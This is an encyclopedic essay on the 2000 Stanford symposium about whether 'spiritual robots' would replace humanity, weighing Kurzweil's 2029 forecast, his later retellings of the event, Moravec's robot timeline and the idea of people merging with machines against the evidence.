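# Kurzweil at the 2000 Stanford symposium "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

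## The symposium, its speakers and the surviving record

"Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" was a public symposium at Stanford University on the afternoon of Saturday, 1 April 2000. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised and moderated it. He brought eight speakers together to argue about whether computers would overtake people within a century, and what would then become of people. The best-known forecast under discussion came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, matching people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. His test for this was the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought people would merge with the machines well before 2100, through implants or by copying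 their minds into computers.

Three days before the event, the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded the full announcement to a mailing list as *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (Engelbart, 2000). It scheduled the symposium for 1 to 5:30 p.m. in room 200 of the Teaching Center in Stanford's Science and Engineering Quad, with free entry and the last third of the programme open to the audience. Seven Stanford bodies sponsored it, including the departments of computer science and philosophy. The technology news site Slashdot also carried a notice, Callison-Burch's *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, which drew more than 300 comments. One commenter suspected an April Fool's joke, arguing that serious philosophers did not advertise like this and that the organisers were promising a videotape only to people who wrote in after the 1st.

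The announcement billed four people as main speakers. Kurzweil had invented a reading machine for the blind and had just published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had written *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Bill Joy had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. John Holland, of the University of Michigan, had invented the genetic algorithm, which evolves solutions to a problem by variation and selection. The other four were panel members: John Koza, whose genetic programming evolves whole computer programs in the same way; Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist working on nanotechnology, or building machines at the scale of molecules; Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine; and Frank Drake, the radio astronomer who headed the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations.

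Hofstadter convened the symposium in response to books that Kurzweil and Moravec had each published in 1999. Both argued that computing would keep improving exponentially until machines surpassed their makers. Part of their case rested on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil added a wider claim, the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technologies, computing above all, improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. The symposium's announcement called the books' scenarios surrealistic and often shocking, but said the books "are not the works of crackpots". The debate became more heated shortly before the event, when *Wired* published an essay by Joy in its April 2000 issue. Joy proposed giving up some technologies as too dangerous, which he called relinquishment. Christine Peterson, who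 ran the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, asked its members to help keep the tone friendly.

### What the question meant

"Spiritual" came from the title of Kurzweil's book and has little to do with religion. He called a machine spiritual if it claimed to have feelings and consciousness and was widely believed. A talk printed that year in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), almost certainly Kurzweil's, argues that such machines will be intelligent enough to convince many of us that they are conscious, while some philosophers will go on objecting that nothing can be conscious without neurotransmitters or DNA-guided protein synthesis. His definition depends on whether people believe the machine, and leaves open whether it feels anything. The announcement used the word more loosely, for machines that would be "deeply emotive" as well as creative. For Kelly, the most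 spiritual event imaginable was contact with extraterrestrials, and he told the audience that building artificial intelligence amounted to the same thing, a meeting with an alien mind (Kelly, 2000, *Spiritual Robots*).

The word "replace" was even vaguer. The announcement combined several different outcomes: researchers making themselves obsolete, minds moving onto the Web, personalities blurring into one another, and today's children or grandchildren becoming the last generation to live a recognisably human life. A woman who copies her mind into a computer and goes on living there has not obviously been replaced by anybody. Kelly, who went through the title word by word, read "replace" as a biologist might and pointed out that one species very rarely displaces another. He counted 2100 as four human generations away, compared with some 400 generations since civilisation began.

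According to The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a report that an audience member wrote four days later, Hofstadter asked his own version of the question, "Who will be 'we' in '93?", where '93 could be 2093, 2493 or any other year that kept the rhyme. If the inhabitants of 2093 say "we" and mean both machines and people, or beings descended from both, it is no longer clear who has replaced whom. The transcript of Kelly's talk partly supports the attendee's memory. Kelly asks "who will we be?", stops, and corrects himself to "who will be we?", which makes sense if the audience had already heard the phrase that afternoon.

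How much the speakers' agreement shows depends partly on how they were chosen. According to The Integrity Papers' report, Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the deck because he did not want a debate on whether a machine could be conscious. Another attendee described the selection more exactly in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000), a post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists. He wrote that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believes that intelligence requires a biological brain, which was quite different from leaving out people who think technology is bad. The panel could therefore include Joy, but it had nobody like the philosopher John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that running a program is enough for a mind. Slashdot's editors had suggested starting with the question Hofstadter set aside, remarking that Aibo, Sony's robot dog, "is not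 Fido".

Hofstadter picked panellists who thought machine intelligence was possible, so their agreement on that point is not evidence that it is. They disagreed about when it would come and what would result. The Extropians post divides the afternoon into two debates. In one, Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to reach human level quickly, while Holland and Koza expected slow progress. The other was about Joy's call for relinquishment.

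Hofstadter also said he had organised the day for selfish reasons, because he hoped to hear a theory that would make sense of mind and matter together. He told the attendee afterwards that he had not heard one. Indiana University's *Human vs Computer Creativity* documents five earlier public symposia that he organised at Stanford, in the autumn of 1997, on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity. He was highly sceptical of the claims but wanted people who knew the subject to debate them in public. By 2023 he had largely abandoned that scepticism. Stanford's centre for computer-based research in the humanities, which hosted him in 1997, was one of the sponsors in 2000.

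### What survives of the talks

The organisers had not planned a webcast, but they filmed the event, and TechNetCast, the webcasting arm of the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, put the recordings online in instalments. Hofstadter's introduction came first, as Steven (2000) reported on 27 May in *Stanford Spiritual Robots Webcast*. In *spiritual robots replace us?*, Tripathi (2000) passed on the schedule on 21 June. By then the talks by Kurzweil, Joy, Moravec, Holland and Kelly were online, the panel discussions were still to come, and the Stanford Channel was selling videotapes. All nine presentations were eventually available, according to the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. Little of this seems to have survived. The saved page of Kelly's talk still has its transcript, but it shows error messages about missing files in place of the video.

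The best evidence is Kelly's transcript and one of Moravec's talk, organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. Both have gaps (Moravec's includes his answers to the audience but leaves out the questions), but they record what the two men argued, at length and in their own words. No transcript of Kurzweil's talk appears to survive, though his is the forecast that people still discuss. Moravec told the audience that Kurzweil had already covered essentially everything he himself would have said, except that Kurzweil preferred to reach machine intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain.

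The rest of the record comes from people who attended, and their reports need care. In the Integrity Papers' report, Moravec says that computers ran at 10 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and had to reach 1,000 or more to imitate living things. In the transcript he says "Now we have a thousand MIPS" and compares that figure to the brain of a guppy. The attendee understated current speeds by a factor of a hundred and presented a speed already reached as a goal. The same report places Holland between Joy and Moravec, but Moravec's transcript opens with what reads like an immediate reply to Joy, and the webcast listing that Tripathi sent round also puts Moravec before Holland.

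The report is still a good source for who clashed with whom, though a poor one for figures and exact positions. Its writer drove 250 miles each way, sat in the hall from eleven in the morning, and is probably a fair witness to the mood and the size of the crowd, estimated in the report at 700 to 800, with an overflow. The writer also clearly liked Joy, disliked what Merkle stood for, and apologised for being unable to recount the specifics of Kelly's talk.

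The press also attended, but only a short excerpt of its coverage is available. The novelist Damien Broderick, who had missed the event, copied a passage from the *Wired News* report into a message to the Extropians list. In the passage, Joy says that the size of computer operating systems seems to follow Moore's law while their function stays fixed, and the crowd howls with laughter. Broderick asked in the message why this was funny (*Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, 2000).

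### Kurzweil's story of the Stanford conference

Kurzweil has often told interviewers that Stanford once held a conference because of his forecast for 2029, and that the experts there thought he was far too optimistic. People now cite the story as evidence that the field badly misjudged the pace of progress, so it is worth checking.

He told it just after the American election of November 2016, in a discussion printed as Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*. In 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that Stanford "got very alarmed" and held an international conference. Two versions date from around the publication of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, one in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) and one in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*. In March 2025 he told it again at a trade fair in Barcelona;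 the site LifeArchitect.ai has a machine-made transcript under the title *Ray Kurzweil*. The details move about a good deal:

| Told in | Source | Who took part | What they thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Worth | AI experts, in a poll | Hundreds of years, if ever; 25% said never |
| June 2024 | Science Friday | About a thousand people from around the world | Everybody agreed it would happen; the average was a hundred years, and nobody said within 30 |
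| About 2024 | BBC Science Focus | 1,000 people | It would happen, but in about a hundred years |
| March 2025 | *Ray Kurzweil* | Several hundred AI experts | About 80% agreed it would happen, but in a hundred years; only Kurzweil expected it by 2029 |

The share of doubters goes from a quarter to none and back to about a fifth, and the typical estimate falls from hundreds of years to one hundred. The meaning of "it" also varies somewhat. In 2016 Kurzweil meant computers with the full range of human intelligence. On Science Friday he meant both passing the Turing test and doing anything a human can do, which are different achievements.

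Kurzweil is probably talking about Hofstadter's symposium. In the Barcelona version he places the conference at Stanford in 2000, and in every version he links it to his 1999 forecast. He could also have remembered a crowd of 700 to 800 as "several hundred" or "about a thousand". This is an inference, though, because he doesn't name Hofstadter or give the symposium's title in any of these versions.

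If it is the same event, the core of the story is accurate. His book did help prompt it, Stanford departments did sponsor it, and Holland and Koza did think he was going too fast. Much of the rest fits poorly with the documents from 2000. The announcement never mentions 2029, and it gives Moravec's book equal billing with Kurzweil's. The organiser, a visiting sceptic from Indiana, had been holding similar public debates at Stanford since 1997, before Kurzweil's book existed, so there is little sign that the university was alarmed. Nine experts were on stage, including Hofstadter. Everyone else attended for free, and although there were surely AI researchers among them, nobody had selected the audience for expertise.

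Moravec's timeline was close to Kurzweil's and much shorter than a century. He told the same audience that his robots would develop over "thirty years, thirty, forty years even", ending with machines that could reason abstractly, and said this was about the time scale the other speakers had been using.

The poll is the hardest part to judge. Neither The Integrity Papers' report nor the Extropians post mentions one, though a vote in which a quarter of the hall said "never" would have been worth reporting. But both writers left out a great deal, so they could have omitted a quick vote on dates, and Merkle did ask for a show of hands at one point, about a nanotechnology design. Kurzweil may also have been remembering a poll from another event. In the 2016 version he goes straight on to a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where he puts the consensus at 50 years. A complete set of the Stanford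 Channel's tapes, including the discussion, would probably settle the matter. Even if the tapes do show a vote, it measured the opinion of whoever came to a free public event on a Saturday afternoon, which is not the same as a consensus of AI experts.

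## Whether machines would reach human-level intelligence around 2029

Kurzweil's Stanford talk is lost, but he made his case at length nine months later in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He argued that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows exponentially, and keeps doing so when one technology reaches its limits and another replaces it. He estimated that the brain performs about 2×10¹⁶ calculations a second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match that speed in the early 2020s. Scans of the brain would then supply the software, and machines would pass the Turing test by 2029.

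### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil had plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, starting with the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 American census. Engineers later moved to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and the curve kept rising through each change. Moore's law describes only the last of these five technologies. By his count, the speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He called this double exponential growth because the growth rate was also increasing.

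He explained the pattern with a small model in which V is the speed of computers per dollar and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which means it grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the same reasoning gives double exponential growth. (The solution he printed has the square of time in the exponent, so it grows more slowly than a double exponential, but his equations do support the claim.) The model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know. If discoveries get harder once the easy ones run out, growth can slow even as tools improve.

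Critics objected that exponential growth always hits a limit, as when rabbits reach Australia and multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil agreed that each technology eventually levels off, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He thought engineers would then switch to another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged the trend in computing separately from Kurzweil's wider law. They thought the law was almost certainly wrong when applied, as Kurzweil had applied it, to the evolution of life and the whole history of technology. A nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have delayed European technology, so neither timetable seems to follow a law. They trusted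 the computing trend far more, because it is hard to think of an event in the previous fifty years that would have stopped it without also ending technological civilisation.

Kurzweil updated his figures in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), a podcast interview. Adjusted for inflation, they rise from 0.000007 calculations a second per dollar in 1939 to half a trillion for a recent Nvidia chip. That is 56 doublings in 86 years, or about one every 18 months. He told Science Friday that the line was absolutely straight on a logarithmic chart, which means ordinary exponential growth, whereas in 2001 he had said that it curved upwards. The exponential trend has therefore held up well, but the extra acceleration that made his dates so early seems to have disappeared. Nanotubes have not replaced silicon either. Today's AI still runs on silicon integrated circuits, with a design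 that suits many simple calculations in parallel.

### The speed of the brain and the price of matching it

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second. He called this figure conservatively high, and noted that Moravec and others thought an efficient simulation might need only a thousandth as much.

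Holland was unhappy with the comparison itself. In Energy Daily's *Can Sentient Machines Evolve* (2003), he said that each element of the brain has 10,000 connections, while each element of the most complicated computers has about 10. He said nobody had any idea what a machine with that many connections per element would be like, so the computers of the day were a poor guide to it.

Kurzweil replied to doubts about his estimate of the brain's speed by saying that an error of several powers of ten would move the date by only a few years. The size of the shift depends on the doubling time. In 2000, $1,000 bought roughly 10⁹ operations a second (the "thousand MIPS" of Moravec's talk), so reaching 2×10¹⁶ takes about 24 doublings. The table shows when $1,000 would buy the speed of a brain, using Kurzweil's estimate, one a thousand times lower, and one ten times higher (as Holland's 10,000 connections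 would imply).

| Calculations a second in the brain | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10¹³ | 2014 | 2021 | 2028 |
| 2×10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2024 | 2036 | 2048 |
| 2×10¹⁷ | 2027 | 2041 | 2055 |

Kurzweil put the date at about 2023 by the formula in his essay and at about 2020 elsewhere in it, and both dates required the fastest rate. He also assumed that neural network calculations would cost at least a hundred times less than ordinary ones, which made his dates about six years earlier.

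At the price Kurzweil gave TWiT, $1,000 now buys 5×10¹⁴ calculations a second, a fortieth of his figure for the brain. His 2001 formula predicts about 5×10¹⁶ for 2025, a hundred times more. In 2000, $1,000 bought 10⁹ calculations a second, so computing per dollar has doubled about every 16 months since then. If that continues, $1,000 will buy the speed of a brain in about 2032, nine years later than he predicted. Even this estimate may be generous, because chipmakers quote their highest speeds for low-precision arithmetic, which is fine for neural networks but hardly comparable with the general-purpose instructions that people counted in 2000.

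Kurzweil has also given a lower target. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he had figured on needing about a trillion calculations a second, 20,000 times fewer than in his essay. At the price he quoted in the same interview, hardware that fast cost less than eight dollars, so perhaps he meant a trillion per dollar. In any case, the $1,000 computer mattered less than he expected, because AI companies trained their models in data centres full of chips and let people use them over the internet.

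### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil accepted that a fast enough computer would not automatically be intelligent. It would also need the right software, and he favoured copying that from the brain. Researchers would begin with thin slices of frozen brains. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record its connections up close. He did not think engineers would have to copy every detail. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, much of it repetitive, so Kurzweil reckoned that the brain's initial design would fit into 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word. Engineers could work out what each region did and write an equivalent. His best example was Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which could already locate and identify sounds.

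Holland thought the forecast failed on software. Only attendees' summaries of his talk remain, but it is fairly clear that he argued software had not followed Moore's law. Kurzweil said that it had, or that something similar applied. One attendee recalled that when Holland asked him why, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Holland later told Energy Daily that hardware performance doubled almost every year and a half, while software performance took at least 20 years to double.

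He argued that speed could not make up the difference, using the board game Go as an example. A player typically has around 250 legal moves, so a program that searches ahead needs about 250 times as much computing, or eight doublings, to look one move further. A larger board makes this worse. He said the field lacked theory, and he compared it to fusion power, where five decades and billions of dollars had not produced a working power station, even though everybody wanted one. He thought a 30-year forecast was not worth much without strong theory.

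He also saw a problem with his own method. To breed an intelligent program, a genetic algorithm needs a way to tell which candidates are better. Humans evolved to survive, and intelligence was one of the traits that helped. Nobody knew what test would lead programs to evolve intelligence too.

Koza's objection concerned how much computation learning requires. According to the same attendee, who admitted to being fuzzy on the details, Koza had used genetic programming to reproduce tiny pieces of human perception or thought, each worth perhaps one second of brain activity, and each had taken about 10¹⁵ operations. It is unclear whether this "brain second" measured the computation needed to learn a skill or estimated the brain's own speed. If he meant the brain's speed, his figure is a twentieth of Kurzweil's and makes human-level computing easier to reach. If he meant learning, a computer of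 the year 2000 would have needed about 12 days for each second's worth (the attendee remembered months), and reproducing a whole mind would require a great many such seconds.

Kurzweil answered the second version well by pointing out that developers have to train a system only once. His team had spent years training one computer to recognise speech from thousands of hours of recordings, and anybody could then download the trained patterns in seconds. AI companies now do much the same, spending heavily to train a model and then running copies of it for everyone.

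He also had a general reply to people who expected all this to take a century. A Nobel laureate on another panel had said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that they were at the current rate of progress, but he thought the rate doubled every decade, so a hundred years' worth would arrive in 25. Steady doubling gives about 30 years, which is close enough, but progress in general has no unit, so it is hard to check that it doubles at all.

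Software has advanced faster than Holland expected. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Holland was right that faster search would not be enough. AlphaGo relied on neural networks that had learned which moves were worth considering and which positions were good, so it could ignore nearly everything else. Games also provide the clear test of success that Holland was missing. As Kurzweil told TWiT, a program can learn from whether it wins, but it is much less obvious what counts as success in language, and developers have had people help train the models.

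Measurements of AI software are even further from Holland's 20 years. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient every year, so the computing needed for a given result halves in under five months. Holland was talking about software in general, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but for AI he was far off. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, but that computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If so, faster hardware helps researchers find better software, which is close to what Kurzweil's model assumed.

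Holland wanted a theory that would do for AI what Maxwell's equations did for electromagnetism, but engineers built capable systems without one. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, an economist's 2005 review of Kurzweil with a new introduction, Quiggin (2026) still compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always 20 years away. The comparison was reasonable in 2000 but is much weaker now, because people use AI for paid work every day, while no fusion plant sells electricity.

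Holland's distrust of long forecasts has held up better, since Kurzweil's date may come true for reasons other than the ones he emphasised. Companies made today's systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, not by scanning a brain. Kurzweil had also mentioned learning from text. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s and then work through all the world's literature, but he thought reverse-engineering the brain was the more compelling plan.

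### How the 2029 forecast stands

On a plain reading of the Turing test, a machine has already passed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. They tested four programs in 1,023 games with students and paid online participants. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, but only 36% of the time without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that they were paying attention.

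However, they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The experiment is good evidence that a program can pass for a person in a short conversation, but much weaker evidence of human-level intelligence. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes a dispute with three positions: some people think that language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, some that they have passed but are not intelligent, and some that they have not passed.

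Kurzweil will win his bet with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, only if a machine passes a harder version of the Turing test. Kapor bet that no machine would pass by 2029, and the loser's money goes to charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. People with brain implants or other machine enhancements do not count as human under the rules, so Kurzweil cannot win through the merger of humans and machines that he forecasts.

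Each of those interviews lasts 24 times as long as one of Jones and Bergen's games, and a committee chooses the judges. The bet appears to still be open, with a final session due in 2029. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). A separate question about a long, adversarial test had a central estimate of May 2029 and a range from November 2026 to October 2033 (Metaculus, 2022).

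Kurzweil has long expected people to argue about whether a machine has passed the Turing test. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was said to have passed in 2014, he was unimpressed and published his conversation with it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), an article on the $20,000 bet, reports that he foresaw a long period of dubious claims. He told TWiT in 2025 that this period had begun, and that by 2029 everyone would agree. He was more cautious in his 1999 book, where he predicted that machines would routinely pass by 2029 but that people would still dispute whether they were as intelligent as humans.

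Kurzweil has also changed the test. He now predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he told TWiT means doing what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time. He called this "actually the same prediction" as the Turing test, but it is much harder to meet. He pointed out himself that a machine with that much expertise would have to hide most of it to pass for a person. In the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of his views, AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights across them, and the Turing test is an inadequate measure of it.

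He does not think AI has met this standard yet. In 2025 he said it was "not quite there yet". In a January 2026 interview, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that people "really won't be convinced in 2026", might be in 2027 or 2028, and would all accept it by 2029. Others use a lower standard. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that the head of Nvidia declared the goal met in March 2026, but that according to recent research papers it had not been.

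Kurzweil's record does not settle the matter. He says that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were right. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions in his 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them. The volunteers rated them true or weakly true only 42% of the time, even though the predictions had two extra years to come true. Armstrong's group still considered this impressive for such specific forecasts. But Kurzweil's much higher rating of himself suggested to them that he made poor use of feedback, so they advised paying more attention to his model of steady exponential growth than to his subjective judgement.

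Compared with experts in each field, AI's results in 2026 are extremely uneven. They are strongest in mathematics, where AI has produced a proof that few human experts could have. In December, a team of Google DeepMind's agents, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026).

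Ordinary research work is harder for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They tended to stick with their first attempt, recycled existing ideas and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The test covered a small set of tasks at one employer with a demanding standard, so it is weak evidence of how close AI is to human level in most professions. But Kurzweil's definition covers every field, so one clear shortfall is enough to show that AI has not met it yet. His 2029 date is three years away, and the Turing test looks like the easier half of his forecast.

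## Whether people would merge with machines, be replaced by them or live beside them

The speakers at Stanford gave three answers to what would become of people if a machine matched them on Kurzweil's date. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, through implants or copied minds. This would require an extremely good connection to the brain, and the person who came out of the process would have to be the same one who went in. Moravec expected robots to succeed us, much as children succeed their parents. That would require no connection to the brain, but the robots would have to manage everything people do now, including the physical work. Kelly expected people and machines to live side by side, because he thought machine minds would be too varied and too unlike ours for any of them to take our place.

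The answers overlap a little. Moravec also mentioned copying minds into computers as one way to escape engineered diseases, and Kelly thought people would redefine themselves over the century.

### Kurzweil's route to a merger

A year before the symposium, Kurzweil had predicted when people would merge with machines. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* (1999), he expected most people to have neural implants in the 2020s to improve their senses, memory and creativity. He expected it to be possible by 2029 to record every relevant detail of a person's brain and recreate it in a computer, and for this to be routine by 2040. In his book, people and computers have merged by 2099, with no clear line between them.

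In *The Human Machine Merger*, a talk he gave to a computer graphics conference three months after Stanford, Kurzweil (2001) explained how brains would connect to machines. The tiny robots he wanted to send through the brain's capillaries to scan it could also stay there. Each would sit close to a nerve fibre and could wirelessly detect, trigger or block its firing. Robots beside the sensory nerves could replace the signals from the real world with those of a virtual one. Others would communicate with each other, creating new connections between neurons that would add memory and let people download knowledge. Kurzweil predicted that most human thinking would be non-biological by 2040, because the biological part stays the same size while the machine part keeps growing.

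That last step depends on what counts as human thinking. Kurzweil said that people were well on the way to merging with machines, since civilisation would grind to a halt if all the machines stopped. But this shows only that people depend on machines, as a diabetic depends on the factory that makes her insulin without having merged with it. Kurzweil's growth curve can be exactly right without people merging with machines if the extra computing sits in data centres and people use it through keyboards and screens.

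Kurzweil has since given later dates. In 2000 he put the singularity, meaning the point where non-biological thinking overtakes biological thinking, in the 2020s or around 2030. His 2005 book moved the singularity to 2045, though he was then describing a much larger transformation, and COSM's *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil* reports that in 2019 he gave 2045 as the date for merging with computers. He expects links between the brain and the cloud in the 2030s. His proposed method of merging has hardly changed. In *Ray Kurzweil* he argues that computers will soon fit inside a blood cell, and that this is how people will "fully merge with AI".

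Brain implants are a long way from this. By September 2025 Elon Musk's company Neuralink had given implants to 12 people with severe paralysis, who used them to control computers by thinking about movement. The device has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 100 million neurons in the brain. The first recipient moved a cursor at about 8 bits a second, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In 2023 two Californian teams turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text or speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, the faster of which is about half the pace of conversation.

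These results are impressive for somebody who cannot move or talk, but a healthy person would gain very little from the operation. Devices that send signals into the brain are also limited. Cochlear implants give deaf people hearing and deep brain stimulators reduce tremors, but nobody can download a memory. Kurzweil's forecast that most people would have implants in the 2020s is almost certain to fail, even if the number of Neuralink recipients has grown a hundredfold since 2025.

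His other forecasts about the body have slipped too. In the graphics talk he said that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. In 2024 he expected this by roughly 2029, at least for diligent people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) adds that in 2009 he expected technology to be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which it could not. Computing has stayed much closer to his schedule, but a merger needs advances in both medicine and computing, so its date probably depends on the slower of the two.

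### Whether the copy would be the same person

Several speakers at Stanford described consciousness as a pattern that could, in principle, run on any material. An attendee remembered either Kurzweil or Moravec comparing consciousness to a pattern in a river, which can last a long time while the water molecules constantly change.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Who am I?*, used the same example to set out the full argument. He wrote that the particles in his body and brain were completely different from those of a few weeks earlier, and that only their organisation had persisted. (This goes too far, as the DNA in most neurons lasts for life, but much of the material does change.) So perhaps a person is this pattern of organisation, and a good enough copy of it would be the person.

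He then raised the main objection himself. Somebody could scan and copy him while he slept. The copy would have all his memories and would pass any test, but Kurzweil would still be in bed, and if the technicians told him in the morning that they no longer needed his old body, he "may beg to differ". He reasoned that the copy would therefore be somebody else, and that copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him. If engineers instead replaced his brain a little at a time, the result would be the same, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so he concluded that gradual replacement must also be the end of him. But his body already replaces itself gradually, which would mean that he is constantly turning into someone else, and he left this puzzle unsolved.

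The doubtful step is treating gradual replacement as equivalent to copying and destroying. Both end with the same arrangement of matter, but only gradual replacement has an unbroken history from the old brain to the new one. The river example has the same problem, because an identical eddy in another river would be a second eddy. If survival depends on continuity, a woman who adds implants over several decades could survive the merger, while a man who has himself scanned in 2040 would die and leave a convincing successor. The question "is it me?" may also have no definite answer in such cases. People would then have to decide whether enough of them carries on to be worth caring about.

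Moravec proposed a much looser version of the pattern view. He suggested that consciousness might be an interpretation of a pattern, so that someone who knew what to look for could find it even in rocks. If so, a careful brain scan seems unnecessary, since a suitable pattern would already exist.

Searle rejected the whole approach in his review of Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books, pointing out that people and machines have no conflict in Kurzweil's future because people have become software. He thought a simulated brain would no more be conscious than simulated digestion could digest a pizza. On his view, moving into a computer kills the person and leaves no conscious being in the machine. Kurzweil chose his words carefully when he told The Christian Science Monitor that the original person, "or at least a very good copy", would emerge in the machine and claim to be the original.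 The copy could make that claim even if the original person had not survived.

### Moravec's robots

Moravec expected robots to start with housework and eventually succeed humans. In his talk he described the Stanford cart, which in 1979 took about five hours to cross 30 metres of cluttered room while mapping about thirty things. By 2000 a computer running at 1,000 MIPS could build a three-dimensional map with hundreds of thousands of points about once a second. To compare this speed with a guppy's brain, he estimated how much efficient code it would take to do the work of a few hundred neurons, such as detecting edges, and scaled up. Kurzweil wanted to simulate the neurons themselves, which takes more computing power.

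Maps mattered commercially because earlier cleaning robots needed a specialist to program each room, which cost more than paying somebody the minimum wage to push a machine around. Robots with two-dimensional maps could run for about a day before getting lost or stuck, and Moravec estimated that three-dimensional maps would extend this to months. He expected that people would then buy robot vacuum cleaners in large numbers, and that the profits would pay for better robots with arms. A universal robot, able to run a different program for each chore, would eventually follow, and then three more generations.

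| Moravec's forecast | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Factory vehicles with three-dimensional maps that ordinary workers can teach new routes | By 2005 | Companies built them, but they spread slowly |
| A vacuum cleaner that maps the house by itself | Before 2010 | Mapping models reached shops around 2010 |
| First universal robot, comparable to a lizard | Perhaps 2010 | No dependable household version yet |
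| Second generation, comparable to a mouse, which learns from good and bad results | About 2020 | Laboratory robots learn this way, but rarely household ones |
| Third generation, which simulates the world and rehearses its actions | No separate date | Research prototypes |
| Fourth generation, which reasons abstractly | About 2030 to 2040 | Language models already reason, without a robot body |

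His forecast of the robot vacuum cleaner was very good. He described a docking station that recharges the machine and empties its dust, which iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, added in 2018. But he was wrong to think that robot vacuums would need maps before they could sell. The first Roomba, released in 2002, had no map and simply turned when it bumped into things, and many people bought it.

The next step took much longer than he expected. Robot vacuum cleaners did become a mass market, but Roborock didn't sell one with an arm, which could pick up a sock, until 2025. That October, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home humanoid, with deliveries planned for 2026. A human operator could steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. Manufacturers have shipped thousands of other humanoids, mostly to laboratories and factories. Robots that walk and carry things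 are no longer unusual, but few can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen without help.

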